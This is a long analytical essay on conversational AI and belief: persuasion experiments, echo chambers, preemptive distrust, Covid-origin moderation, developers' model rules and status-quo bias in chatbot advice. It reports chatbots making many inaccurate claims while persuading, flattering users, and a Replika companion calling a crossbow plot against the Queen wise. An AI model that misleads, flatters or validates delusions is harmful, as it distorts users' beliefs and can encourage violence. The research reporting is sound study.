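*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and in the average condition, their agreement rose 9.4 points more than a control group's.

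Models given the person's initial opinion or personal details were less than one point more persuasive. Instructions had a larger effect: telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Training a model to choose the replies most likely to change minds raised the effect of one small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A political camp would therefore not need the resources of a leading laboratory to build a persuasive assistant.

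Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. A chatbot can also mislead people with true claims by leaving others out, a researcher warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

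Choices between candidates seem harder to shift than views on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, though this is more than political advertising usually achieves. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on existing supporters, and more when they discussed policies rather than personality. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. The chatbots were supposed to stick to the facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims.

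By 2026, AI could persuade people more effectively than experts could, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

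The advantage came from speed and volume. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People in these conversations were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. Gooen asks how much of an advantage honest assistants will have in winning people over, and this evidence suggests they have almost none in a single conversation. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* adds that if very persuasive arguments for false conclusions become common, finding an argument convincing is no longer much of a reason to believe it. That would make argument less useful for correcting both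 values and facts.

### Whether values move differently from facts

The effects fade at very different rates.

| Experiment | Subject | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | Belief down about 20% | Still lower after 2 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after 1 month |
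| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | About a third after 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Factual beliefs may stay changed while political attitudes drift back, but the experiments don't establish this because they used different models, questions and intervals. In the conspiracy dialogues, the chatbot also argued for the truth, so whatever participants read afterwards was likely to agree with the chatbot, whereas someone persuaded to support a policy soon hears opposing arguments again. A proper test would have the same people discuss both factual and evaluative claims, then track their views on each for the same length of time.

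None of these studies isolates values, either. Support for a policy combines beliefs about what it will do with beliefs about what matters, and a stream of facts presumably changes mainly the first kind. Someone could come to favour a carbon tax after learning that it costs less than they thought, without caring any more about future generations. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that people defer to AI's moral advice, though not blindly, so conversation can probably change moral judgements too, but how long such changes last is a separate question.

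*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. But a conversation's effect on attitudes can be a poor guide to its effect on actions, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. In another contest between AI and professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received new money to give or keep, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

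For Gooen's camps, the fading of the effect matters more than its initial size. A single conversation loses most of its influence within months, so an assistant would have to keep talking to people to maintain the effect. People use assistants repeatedly, but nobody knows whether the effects build up. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added together, ten conversations would move someone 19 points, but people might well become harder to move each time.

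Today's leading assistants also don't yet behave like rival camps. Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, had more than 4,000 Americans each discuss policy with one of six leading models. They compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. The six models influenced people in fairly similar ways, mostly in the same direction as the polls had. Unlike the polls on American policy, the conversations did not bring supporters of the two parties closer together. Dale and colleagues suggest flattery as one possible reason.

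Camps could still form if people came to distrust the assistants that others use. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, along with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced the correction of their beliefs by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 22% of those who saw the warning completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who did not see it. Those who saw the warning also wrote more and argued back. Most of the correction survived one short message from a stranger, but an assistant that people already trusted could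 repeat the warning every day.

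## Echo chambers that teach distrust of outsiders, and assistants that could do the same

The warning that ChatGPT favoured the other party made people harder to correct, even though they still talked to it. Some communities constantly give their members similar warnings about almost everyone outside. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves the term "echo chamber" for such communities and distinguishes them from epistemic bubbles, where outside voices are merely missing.

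A bubble can form by accident. People choose friends because they like them, then get their news from those friends and hear mostly what they already think. They have no particular reason to distrust outsiders, so meeting one may be enough to burst the bubble. The students in Beijing who began following foreign news after a few newsletters and quizzes had been in a similar position.

In an echo chamber, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because the community praises its own sources and discredits all others. Members must also share certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Outside information can therefore reach them freely without having much effect, so an echo chamber could last without a firewall.

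### Rush Limbaugh's audience

Nguyen's main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's 2008 study of conservative media in the United States, especially the radio host Rush Limbaugh. They found that Limbaugh constantly attacked the "mainstream media", used a private vocabulary that set his listeners apart, and countered opposing views with explanations that questioned both the views and the honesty of anyone who held them. His listeners kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with the other side. Some of them presumably distrusted the mainstream media before they started listening, so Limbaugh may have sustained their distrust more than he created it.

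Nguyen thinks echo chambers also exist on the left and believes he has seen them form around diets, exercise programmes, theories of child-rearing and some academic subfields.

Contact with outsiders can even strengthen an echo chamber. In 2016, members of an online forum believed that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child sex trafficking ring run by leading Democrats. One of them went in with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Other members concluded that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

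Believers in a conspiracy may treat thousands of independent climate scientists as if they all spoke for one hidden source, and so give them far too little weight. This is roughly the reverse of the double-counting in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

Distrusting nearly everyone is sometimes correct. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been wise to assume that most people were corrupt and trying to mislead. Someone who had learned the same distrust in the wrong setting could reason just as carefully and be wrong about almost everything.

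### Warning people in advance

*Evidential Preemption* (Endre Begby, 2021) describes one way to build this resistance. A speaker makes a claim and adds that other people will deny it. Begby argues that a listener with good reason to trust the speaker about the claim also has good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of the evidence, and so can discount the denial when it comes. The technique can be honest, as when a doctor warns a patient about alarming rumours online. Begby calls its manipulative use "epistemic grooming".

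Suppose a listener is 80% sure of a claim. Without a warning, the listener might expect outsiders to deny it with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a denial would then lower the listener's belief to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

Now the source warns that outsiders will deny the claim whether or not it is true. If the listener accepts this and puts both probabilities at 0.9, belief after a denial is

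(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.80

The denial has stopped being evidence about the claim. It may still be evidence about the source, which made a prediction that came true. Suppose the listener is 60% sure that the source is reliable, and expects a denial with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.6 if it isn't. After a denial, trust in the source rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69

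Belief in the claim can rise too. If a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one is right half the time, the listener goes from 80% sure of the claim to about 85% sure, purely because outsiders denied it.

These increases depend on the figure of 0.6, which assumes that outsiders attack unreliable sources less than reliable ones. The opposite is usually more plausible, since unreliable sources make more claims that deserve denial. The table shows how the listener's 60% trust changes under different assumptions.

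| Chance of a denial if the source is unreliable | Trust after a denial | Trust if nobody denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 59% | 75% |

An echo chamber therefore needs a story about why outsiders single it out. Nguyen invents a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone else's minds. The leader adds that the ghosts hate the cult for knowing about them and will call its members lunatics. Followers who believe this expect more abuse if their leader is right than if he is wrong.

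Trust doesn't have to keep rising with each critic's denial. Ten denials would raise it from 60% to 99% if members counted each one separately, but members who think all the critics take orders from the same place should count the ten denials as one.

In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Tim Butzer (2024) argues that warning listeners about disagreement does not itself protect a belief from that disagreement. If a passer-by says that it is 2 pm and adds that other people may say it is 4 pm, a rational listener should become less sure of the time, because the warning reveals that people disagree. When someone later says it is 4 pm, the listener has already allowed for most of that disagreement. A law professor's warning about television pundits may seem more effective, but only because the listener already trusted the professor more and would have dismissed the pundits anyway.

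The philosopher Thomas Kelly adds a case in which two equally qualified experts are each ready to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one the listener meets first. If warnings worked as Begby claims, the coin toss would determine what the listener ought to believe. Begby accepts that the warning fails in this case, but maintains that it can work when the listener has good reason to trust one expert and knows nothing about the other. Butzer replies that even then the listener should become slightly less sure when warned.

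Butzer seems right about how people should reason. But many people may not lower their confidence when they hear the warning, and it then protects them from the criticism without weakening their belief. The warning about ChatGPT's politics worked on participants who had no special reason to trust whoever wrote it.

### How distrust can grow without a designer

Nguyen suspects that someone usually sets up an echo chamber on purpose, or at least keeps it going, because control over trust is a useful source of power. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, explains how one could grow from ordinary reasoning. Nobody can check everything alone, so people look for others whose judgement they can rely on. They have only their existing beliefs to go on, so they choose people who mostly agree with them, and the agreement makes them more confident. People who disagree with them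 on issue after issue begin to seem wrong more often than if they were guessing, and Begby calls these people "anti-peers".

Disagreement from an anti-peer, someone you expect to be wrong more often than right, is a reason to feel more certain. If someone is 70% sure of a claim and thinks an opponent is right about only 40% of yes-or-no questions, hearing the opponent deny the claim raises their confidence to about 78%.

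Nguyen's account exposes a weak point in this reasoning. If someone who believes in the Paleo diet chooses advisers because they believe in it too, their agreement is guaranteed and should add very little confidence. Begby's reasoners avoid giving that agreement too much weight only if they remember how they chose their friends and discount it accordingly. Begby replies to the general worry about echo chambers by arguing that a trusted circle may be the best defence available when opponents really are trying to deceive, even if everybody would be better off in a less hostile society.

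The problem is worse for values. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if no test can show whether a supposed expert really is one, and suggests that morality may be an example. A follower who doubts a leader's moral judgement can only compare it with other people's, and the leader may have discredited those people.

### What an assistant would need

A radio host says the same thing to millions of people, and advance warnings are useful to him because he won't be there when his listeners meet the critics. An assistant could respond at that moment, since a user who had just read a troubling article could paste it in and get a reply to that article within seconds. Begby notes that preemption can also be done after the event, by saying, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?"

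Constant availability would help most if the assistant also had a memory. Many chatbots already keep records of past conversations and draw on them in later answers. An assistant with such records could track which newspapers a user had begun to read and which relatives had been arguing with the user. The British persuasion experiments suggest that personal details matter less for the rebuttal itself. The assistant would not have to lie, since the truthful flatterer that Chandra and colleagues modelled could be a chatbot that looks up documents and cites its sources.

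An assistant with all these abilities still wouldn't attack outsiders unless something caused it to, and training that rewards flattery would not obviously do that. A flattering assistant would tell someone who admires the BBC that the BBC is excellent, so it would deepen distrust mainly in users who were already distrustful. It would probably spread distrust to other people only if a developer designed it to or a government required it.

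Users would also have to distrust other assistants. Otherwise they could open another window and get a second opinion, with no risk and almost no effort.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots were about three times as likely to agree as to disagree, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. Godel readily agreed with the claim that feminists are unstable, but ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, objected to a sweeping statement about religious people.

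All five are now obsolete. The test was also ambiguous, because a chatbot that agrees that climate change is a serious threat may be flattering the user or just repeating what most of its sources say. Newer studies separate the two by asking the same question for different users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites one by Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models showed less of their usual liberal bias when the prompt identified the user as conservative. It also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which arguing with a model over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as asking it a direct question.

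*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, but that sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. Even if the slight upward trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the chatbots the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. Those chatbots did not polarise people's choices.

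These results don't make a chatbot an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition, which depends on what members learn to think of outsiders. The tests only record how a chatbot treats the user's own opinion. To test for an echo chamber, researchers would have to show a chatbot an article that the user dislikes and record whether it answers the argument or attacks the author's honesty. There seems to be little evidence on this.

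### Delusions that users and chatbots sustain together

Some people have reportedly lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin describes the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one".

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026) that such delusions belong jointly to the user and the chatbot. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that people do some of their thinking with the help of things and people around them. Someone with a failing memory, for example, may rely on a notebook so heavily that it becomes part of how they remember. A chatbot can serve as a notebook too, but it also answers like a companion. People normally check their sense of reality against other people's, for example by asking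 whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A chatbot seems to offer the same check, but it usually starts from whatever the user has told it.

Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. Sarai called the plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler observes that people with delusions often don't act on them. She speculates that Sarai's approval may have made Chail's delusions feel real enough to act on, though one case cannot settle this.

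In a later case, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that she could bring back her dead brother. According to Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), one message read, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Sarai had also reassured Chail that he was not mad. Reassurance like this comes close to preemption because it contradicts what friends and doctors are likely to say, though neither message contained a claim that they were lying.

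*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations supplied by people who said chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots flattered them heavily and encouraged grand ideas about themselves, and many users came to believe the chatbot was conscious. Because the participants all reported harm, their logs cannot show how common such conversations are.

Osler thinks chatbots are in some ways more dangerous than cults, because joining a cult takes effort or bad luck, while a chatbot is always available and already agreeable. Many people also want chatbots to be agreeable. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that when OpenAI released a less flattering model in August 2025, users complained, and the company promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". Fact-checking would not fully solve the problem, because a chatbot can't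 verify private claims, such as whether a user's mother is hiding an inheritance.

These delusions are unlikely to lock in a society's values, though, because each is built around one person and has no community to pass it on. Osler points out that even people who reinforce a friend's false belief have their own view of the world, whereas a chatbot keeps the user at the centre of the conversation.

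### Products sold as alternatives to biased rivals

Many people could come to share the same distrust if a company sold a product that taught it. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. Musk promoted it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he accused of left-wing bias. Conservapedia started in 2006 with a similar complaint and never came close to Wikipedia's readership, but volunteers wrote its articles. A language model can write an encyclopedia for any worldview at little cost.

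Complaints about bias in AI have some basis. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a well-known political questionnaire, though it adds that such answers depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the model. A company that tells customers about a competitor's slant may be right, and customers who then use both products are better informed.

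Grokipedia's launch did not create an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. The site took many of its early articles from Wikipedia, with a notice saying so, and readers could easily compare the two. It would create an echo chamber only if criticism of one rival grew into distrust of every outside source, simply for being outside, and the site taught that distrust in its own answers.

### Whether echo chambers are rare

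Several researchers think the worry is exaggerated. Nguyen discusses a study by Nelson and Webster, who found that American liberals and conservatives visited the same news sites and spent similar amounts of time there. Flaxman and colleagues found that social media seemed to increase people's exposure to the other side. Nguyen replies that these findings are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, whose members may read a newspaper every day without believing any of it.

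The reply is fair, but there is still little evidence about echo chambers themselves. Showing how common they are would require measuring whom people trust and how that trust changes after contact with outsiders. Researchers have not agreed on what to measure, and *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that they have defined both terms in so many ways that their findings are inconsistent and sometimes impossible to compare.

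It is also less certain that exposure to opposing views strengthens echo chambers than that it often fails to weaken them. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Escaping the Echo Chamber* mentions a study in which exposure to opposing views online increased polarisation, but adds that the "backfire effect", where correcting people makes them more convinced of their error, has proved difficult to replicate. GPT-4 Turbo's arguments with conspiracy believers did not backfire on average either. But nobody established how many of these believers were in echo chambers, and they had agreed to talk to the model, so the most distrustful people may have stayed away.

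### How Derek Black left

If distrust keeps people in an echo chamber, they may need to trust someone outside it before facts can change their minds. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, a neo-Nazi's child who became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to his Shabbat dinners and slowly won Black's trust. Over several years, Black gave up the old beliefs, read and listened widely, and became a public opponent of the movement.

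Nguyen says a member can, in theory, escape an echo chamber by suspending all beliefs about whom to trust and starting again with provisional trust in everyone. Members rarely see a reason to do this, though, because they already have an explanation for everything outsiders say. Friendship gave Black a reason, but Black's story is famous because it ended well, and we can't tell from it how many others accept such invitations without changing their minds. Black was also both shunned and befriended, so the case can't show what either would have done alone.

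Black met Stevenson only after leaving home for college, away from the family that had taught Black to distrust outsiders. People who rely on an assistant take it with them when they move, so an assistant that had taught them the same distrust could comment on every new friend they made.

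## The origin of Covid-19, and rules that tell platforms and assistants to follow expert consensus

Members of an echo chamber learn to dismiss outside experts, whereas many platforms and AI developers try to build deference to experts into their products. On most questions this leaves people better informed. But experts are sometimes wrong, and sometimes they seem to agree before anyone has investigated properly. A rule that protects their view can then make the mistake harder to discover. Facebook faced this problem in 2021 with the origin of Covid-19.

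### A rule that lasted 107 days

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that claimed Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020), a post the company updated for more than a year, listed this among several "debunked" claims after consultation with the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies. The other examples all concerned vaccines, such as the claim that catching the disease was safer than getting the vaccine. Someone who believed that might go unvaccinated and die, whereas a belief about where the virus came from carried no comparable danger to the believer.

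Deleting a post only makes a claim harder for readers to find, but Facebook also threatened to remove accounts, pages and groups that repeatedly shared claims on the list. It made the administrators of some offending groups approve every post in advance. Losing an account is a mild punishment, so people who spread the claim faced some coercion, though their readers did not.

Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and the advice of public health experts. Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man-made* (2021) links the change to a renewed debate about where the virus came from. President Joe Biden had just announced that he had ordered his aides to investigate, and that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories.

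A virus can come from a laboratory without being man-made. A researcher could have caught a natural virus from a sample collected in a cave and carried it out of the building. The wording of Facebook's rule did not cover this possibility, but AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the rule as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory", which would include an accidental leak. If an international news agency understood the rule that way, many users and group administrators probably did too, and they had a reason to avoid the whole subject.

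Facebook's methods could also repeat one fact-checking mistake across many posts. Its software looked for copies of stories that fact-checkers had rejected, and in March 2020 it put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 articles, an average of roughly 10,000 posts per article. Rosen reports that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. This figure doesn't show how much the warnings reduced viewing, because Rosen does not give the figure for similar posts without a warning, and people scroll past most posts anyway.

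The rule didn't stop the search for the virus's origin, but it is hard to tell how much the rule hindered it. In mid-May, while the rule was still in force, 18 scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident.

Official bodies still disagreed in 2025. That June, a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals to people, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not provided. The CIA had leaned towards a laboratory origin in January, with low confidence. The FBI and the US Department of Energy had done so earlier, while several other American agencies favoured a natural origin. In 2023, almost all of the agencies had agreed that the virus was not genetically engineered. The claim that Facebook named therefore has less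 official support than the broader claim of a laboratory origin, which Facebook's rule may have discouraged.

Facebook had tied its rule to what health authorities thought, so the rule changed when the authorities became less sure. This is a safeguard, but it worked only because scientists, journalists and intelligence agencies could investigate the virus's origin without Facebook's help. Under the rule, an ordinary user with good evidence had no way to reopen the question.

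### What developers and governments want assistants to do

People may notice when a platform removes their posts, but an assistant that gives one hypothesis a page and another a single sentence leaves no similar sign. The rules for how much space it gives each hypothesis therefore matter a great deal.

The two leading American developers publish the rules for their assistants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does the same for the Claude models. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits the language models that US federal agencies may buy. China's interim measures on generative AI have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the Chinese public.

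| Rules | On questions of fact | On contested and moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Follow reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support | Describe the significant views without taking a side, except on grave violations of human rights |
| Anthropic | Weigh the evidence and state clearly what it shows | Give balanced information where informed people disagree |
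| White House | Put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and favour no ideology |
| China's measures | Improve accuracy, within what the law allows | Uphold "core socialist values" |

OpenAI wants assistants to divide their attention between views according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". The two usually go together, but a hypothesis can have few supporters because few people have looked into it. Suppose that nine in ten virologists favoured a natural origin, but hardly any had searched for signs of a leak and the relevant records were unavailable. An assistant that went by acceptance would give most of its attention to a natural origin, even though the evidence would be thin on both sides and would support a much more even answer.

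The company revised the document in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A hypothesis under investigation is often unsupported without being false. If a user asks how a leak could have happened, an assistant that treats unsupported premises as false will correct the user when it should explain what is known and what isn't.

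On moral questions, OpenAI tells its assistants to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which an assistant should clearly call wrong. The exception depends on which moral questions people have already settled. An assistant following the same method in Britain in 1770 would have treated slavery as an ordinary moral question and described laws and norms that mostly favoured it.

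OpenAI seems aware of this danger. It warns that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and its example of what to avoid is an evasive answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre, of the kind that Chinese models often produce. Assistants should also argue for almost any position on request. With such an assistant, a British reformer of 1770 could have got the best case against slavery, but someone who had never thought of objecting to slavery would not have asked for it.

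Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the models' default neutrality, and OpenAI acknowledges that users of those products may not know that this has happened. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the assistant to oppose affirmative action.

Anthropic relies less on rules. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might have written, and to find the best action where those rules would fail. The constitution says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* adds that the company may issue more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice. This approach could do better than a fixed rule when a consensus is premature, because a model that weighs the evidence itself can detect that it is weak. But the approach is harder for outsiders to check,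 and because millions of people consult the same model, poor judgement would affect them all.

The American order applies only to what the government buys, so a developer that ignores it loses the government as a customer but can still sell the same model to everyone else. GovExec (2025) reports that agencies had to review existing contracts and update their internal rules by 11 March 2026. The order forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its example is diversity, equity and inclusion. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, developers may still build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it.

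*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House, 2025) repeats the passage on uncertainty for federal agencies, and that passage suits the origin of Covid-19 well. An assistant that followed it would report that the evidence is incomplete and that official bodies disagree. But in April 2025 the White House had put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin, so an official judging whether a model was truthful would already know the White House's conclusion. In Washington, at least, the view that was awkward to question had changed in four years from a natural origin to a laboratory leak.

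China's measures give the state final authority. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot meet the standard by making its model refuse all questions about politics. As with the firewall, any coercion is directed at the supplier, and the user gets an answer.

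Models also don't always do what their written rules require. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published principles. The best Anthropic model averaged 84%, and the best OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did well at presenting varied political opinions but worse at avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current products.

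### Why deference helps, and when it entrenches a mistake

Most people can't test a vaccine or date a fossil, so they have to trust somebody. Suppose experts are right about 95 questions in 100, and people who work things out alone are right about 70. Someone who always defers to the experts makes 5 mistakes instead of 30. It would be foolish to stop deferring to them because of one dispute about the origin of Covid-19.

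However, everyone who defers makes the same five mistakes, and only the few who don't defer are left to correct them. If a mistaken consensus has a 20% chance of being overturned in any decade, half of all such mistakes will be overturned in about 30 years. If the people who would have overturned them start to defer too, and the chance drops to 5%, overturning half will take about 135 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether researchers defer matters much more than whether the public does.

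Deference can therefore entrench a belief when the official view is wrong and the evidence against it is hard to find. The second condition matters a lot, because when experts are wrong about something anybody can check, someone will soon point it out. The evidence about the first cases of Covid-19 was mostly in China, held by institutions that had reasons not to share it.

Some writers see a large benefit in the way assistants defer. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, suggests that chatbots could counteract the polarising effect of social media, and credits earlier writing that year by the philosopher Dan Williams and the journalists John Burn-Murdoch and Dylan Matthews. Kotran argues that social media companies make money from attention, whether or not a post is accurate, while AI developers build mainly for businesses such as law firms and banks, which need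 accurate answers, and everyone else benefits too. Kotran notes that OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and that in a 2026 survey 42% of American adults used chatbots to look for information. If those people would otherwise be scrolling through a feed, they are probably seeing better sources.

These figures measure how many people chatbots reach, not whether anyone's opinions have become more moderate. The incentive is also narrower than it looks, because a law firm will complain if an assistant invents a court case but has no similar reason to care what it tells people about abortion. Gooen's betting assistants had the same limit. The best evidence for Kotran's side is probably the experiment by Dale and colleagues, in which chatbots mostly moved opinion the way deliberative polls had but did not bring the two parties' supporters closer together.

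Whether the models themselves test as moderate depends on the questions. Earlier studies gave them abstract questionnaires and found them left of centre. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) also tested 66 models on Swiss referendums, where voters decide on concrete proposals. On these, the models agreed most with two centrist parties, and Barmettler compares them to "cautious civil servants". Some models were inconsistent between languages. One Mistral model gave the same answer in different languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

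Chatbots often give different people different answers, but both the hope that they moderate opinion and the fear that they impose an official view depend on everyone getting roughly the same one. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded wording in a question shifted the support that models expressed, and changed which side some models supported. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models often expressed progressive views on the environment but moved towards whatever ideology the user stated. A campaigner and an opponent who each ask in their own vocabulary may both come away feeling that a neutral source agrees with them. That would weaken an official consensus and do nothing to moderate opinion.

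### Advice that favours whatever is already in place

Deferring to experts is also a problem when a value judgement passes as a finding. Experts can estimate how many birds a wind farm kills and how much carbon it saves, but their expertise can't establish how many birds are worth a tonne of carbon. Chatbots answer that kind of question as readily as any other, and their answers depend heavily on which policy already exists.

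Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in a 2026 study of advice on climate-related decisions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should stop during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against the pause. In the other, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

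The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That came to 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 answers. On average, the chatbots backed a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new. An adviser who looked only at the trade-off would have backed both equally often. In at least 36% of the matched pairs, a chatbot backed the existing plan but not the same plan when it was new.

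Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models behaved the same way, so switching to another assistant would not help much.

Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repealing a rule costs money, people have made plans around it, and its survival is weak evidence that it is tolerable. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes concedes that favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. So a prompt that mentions an existing policy contains some extra information, but it is hard to believe that this information should reverse the answer so often.

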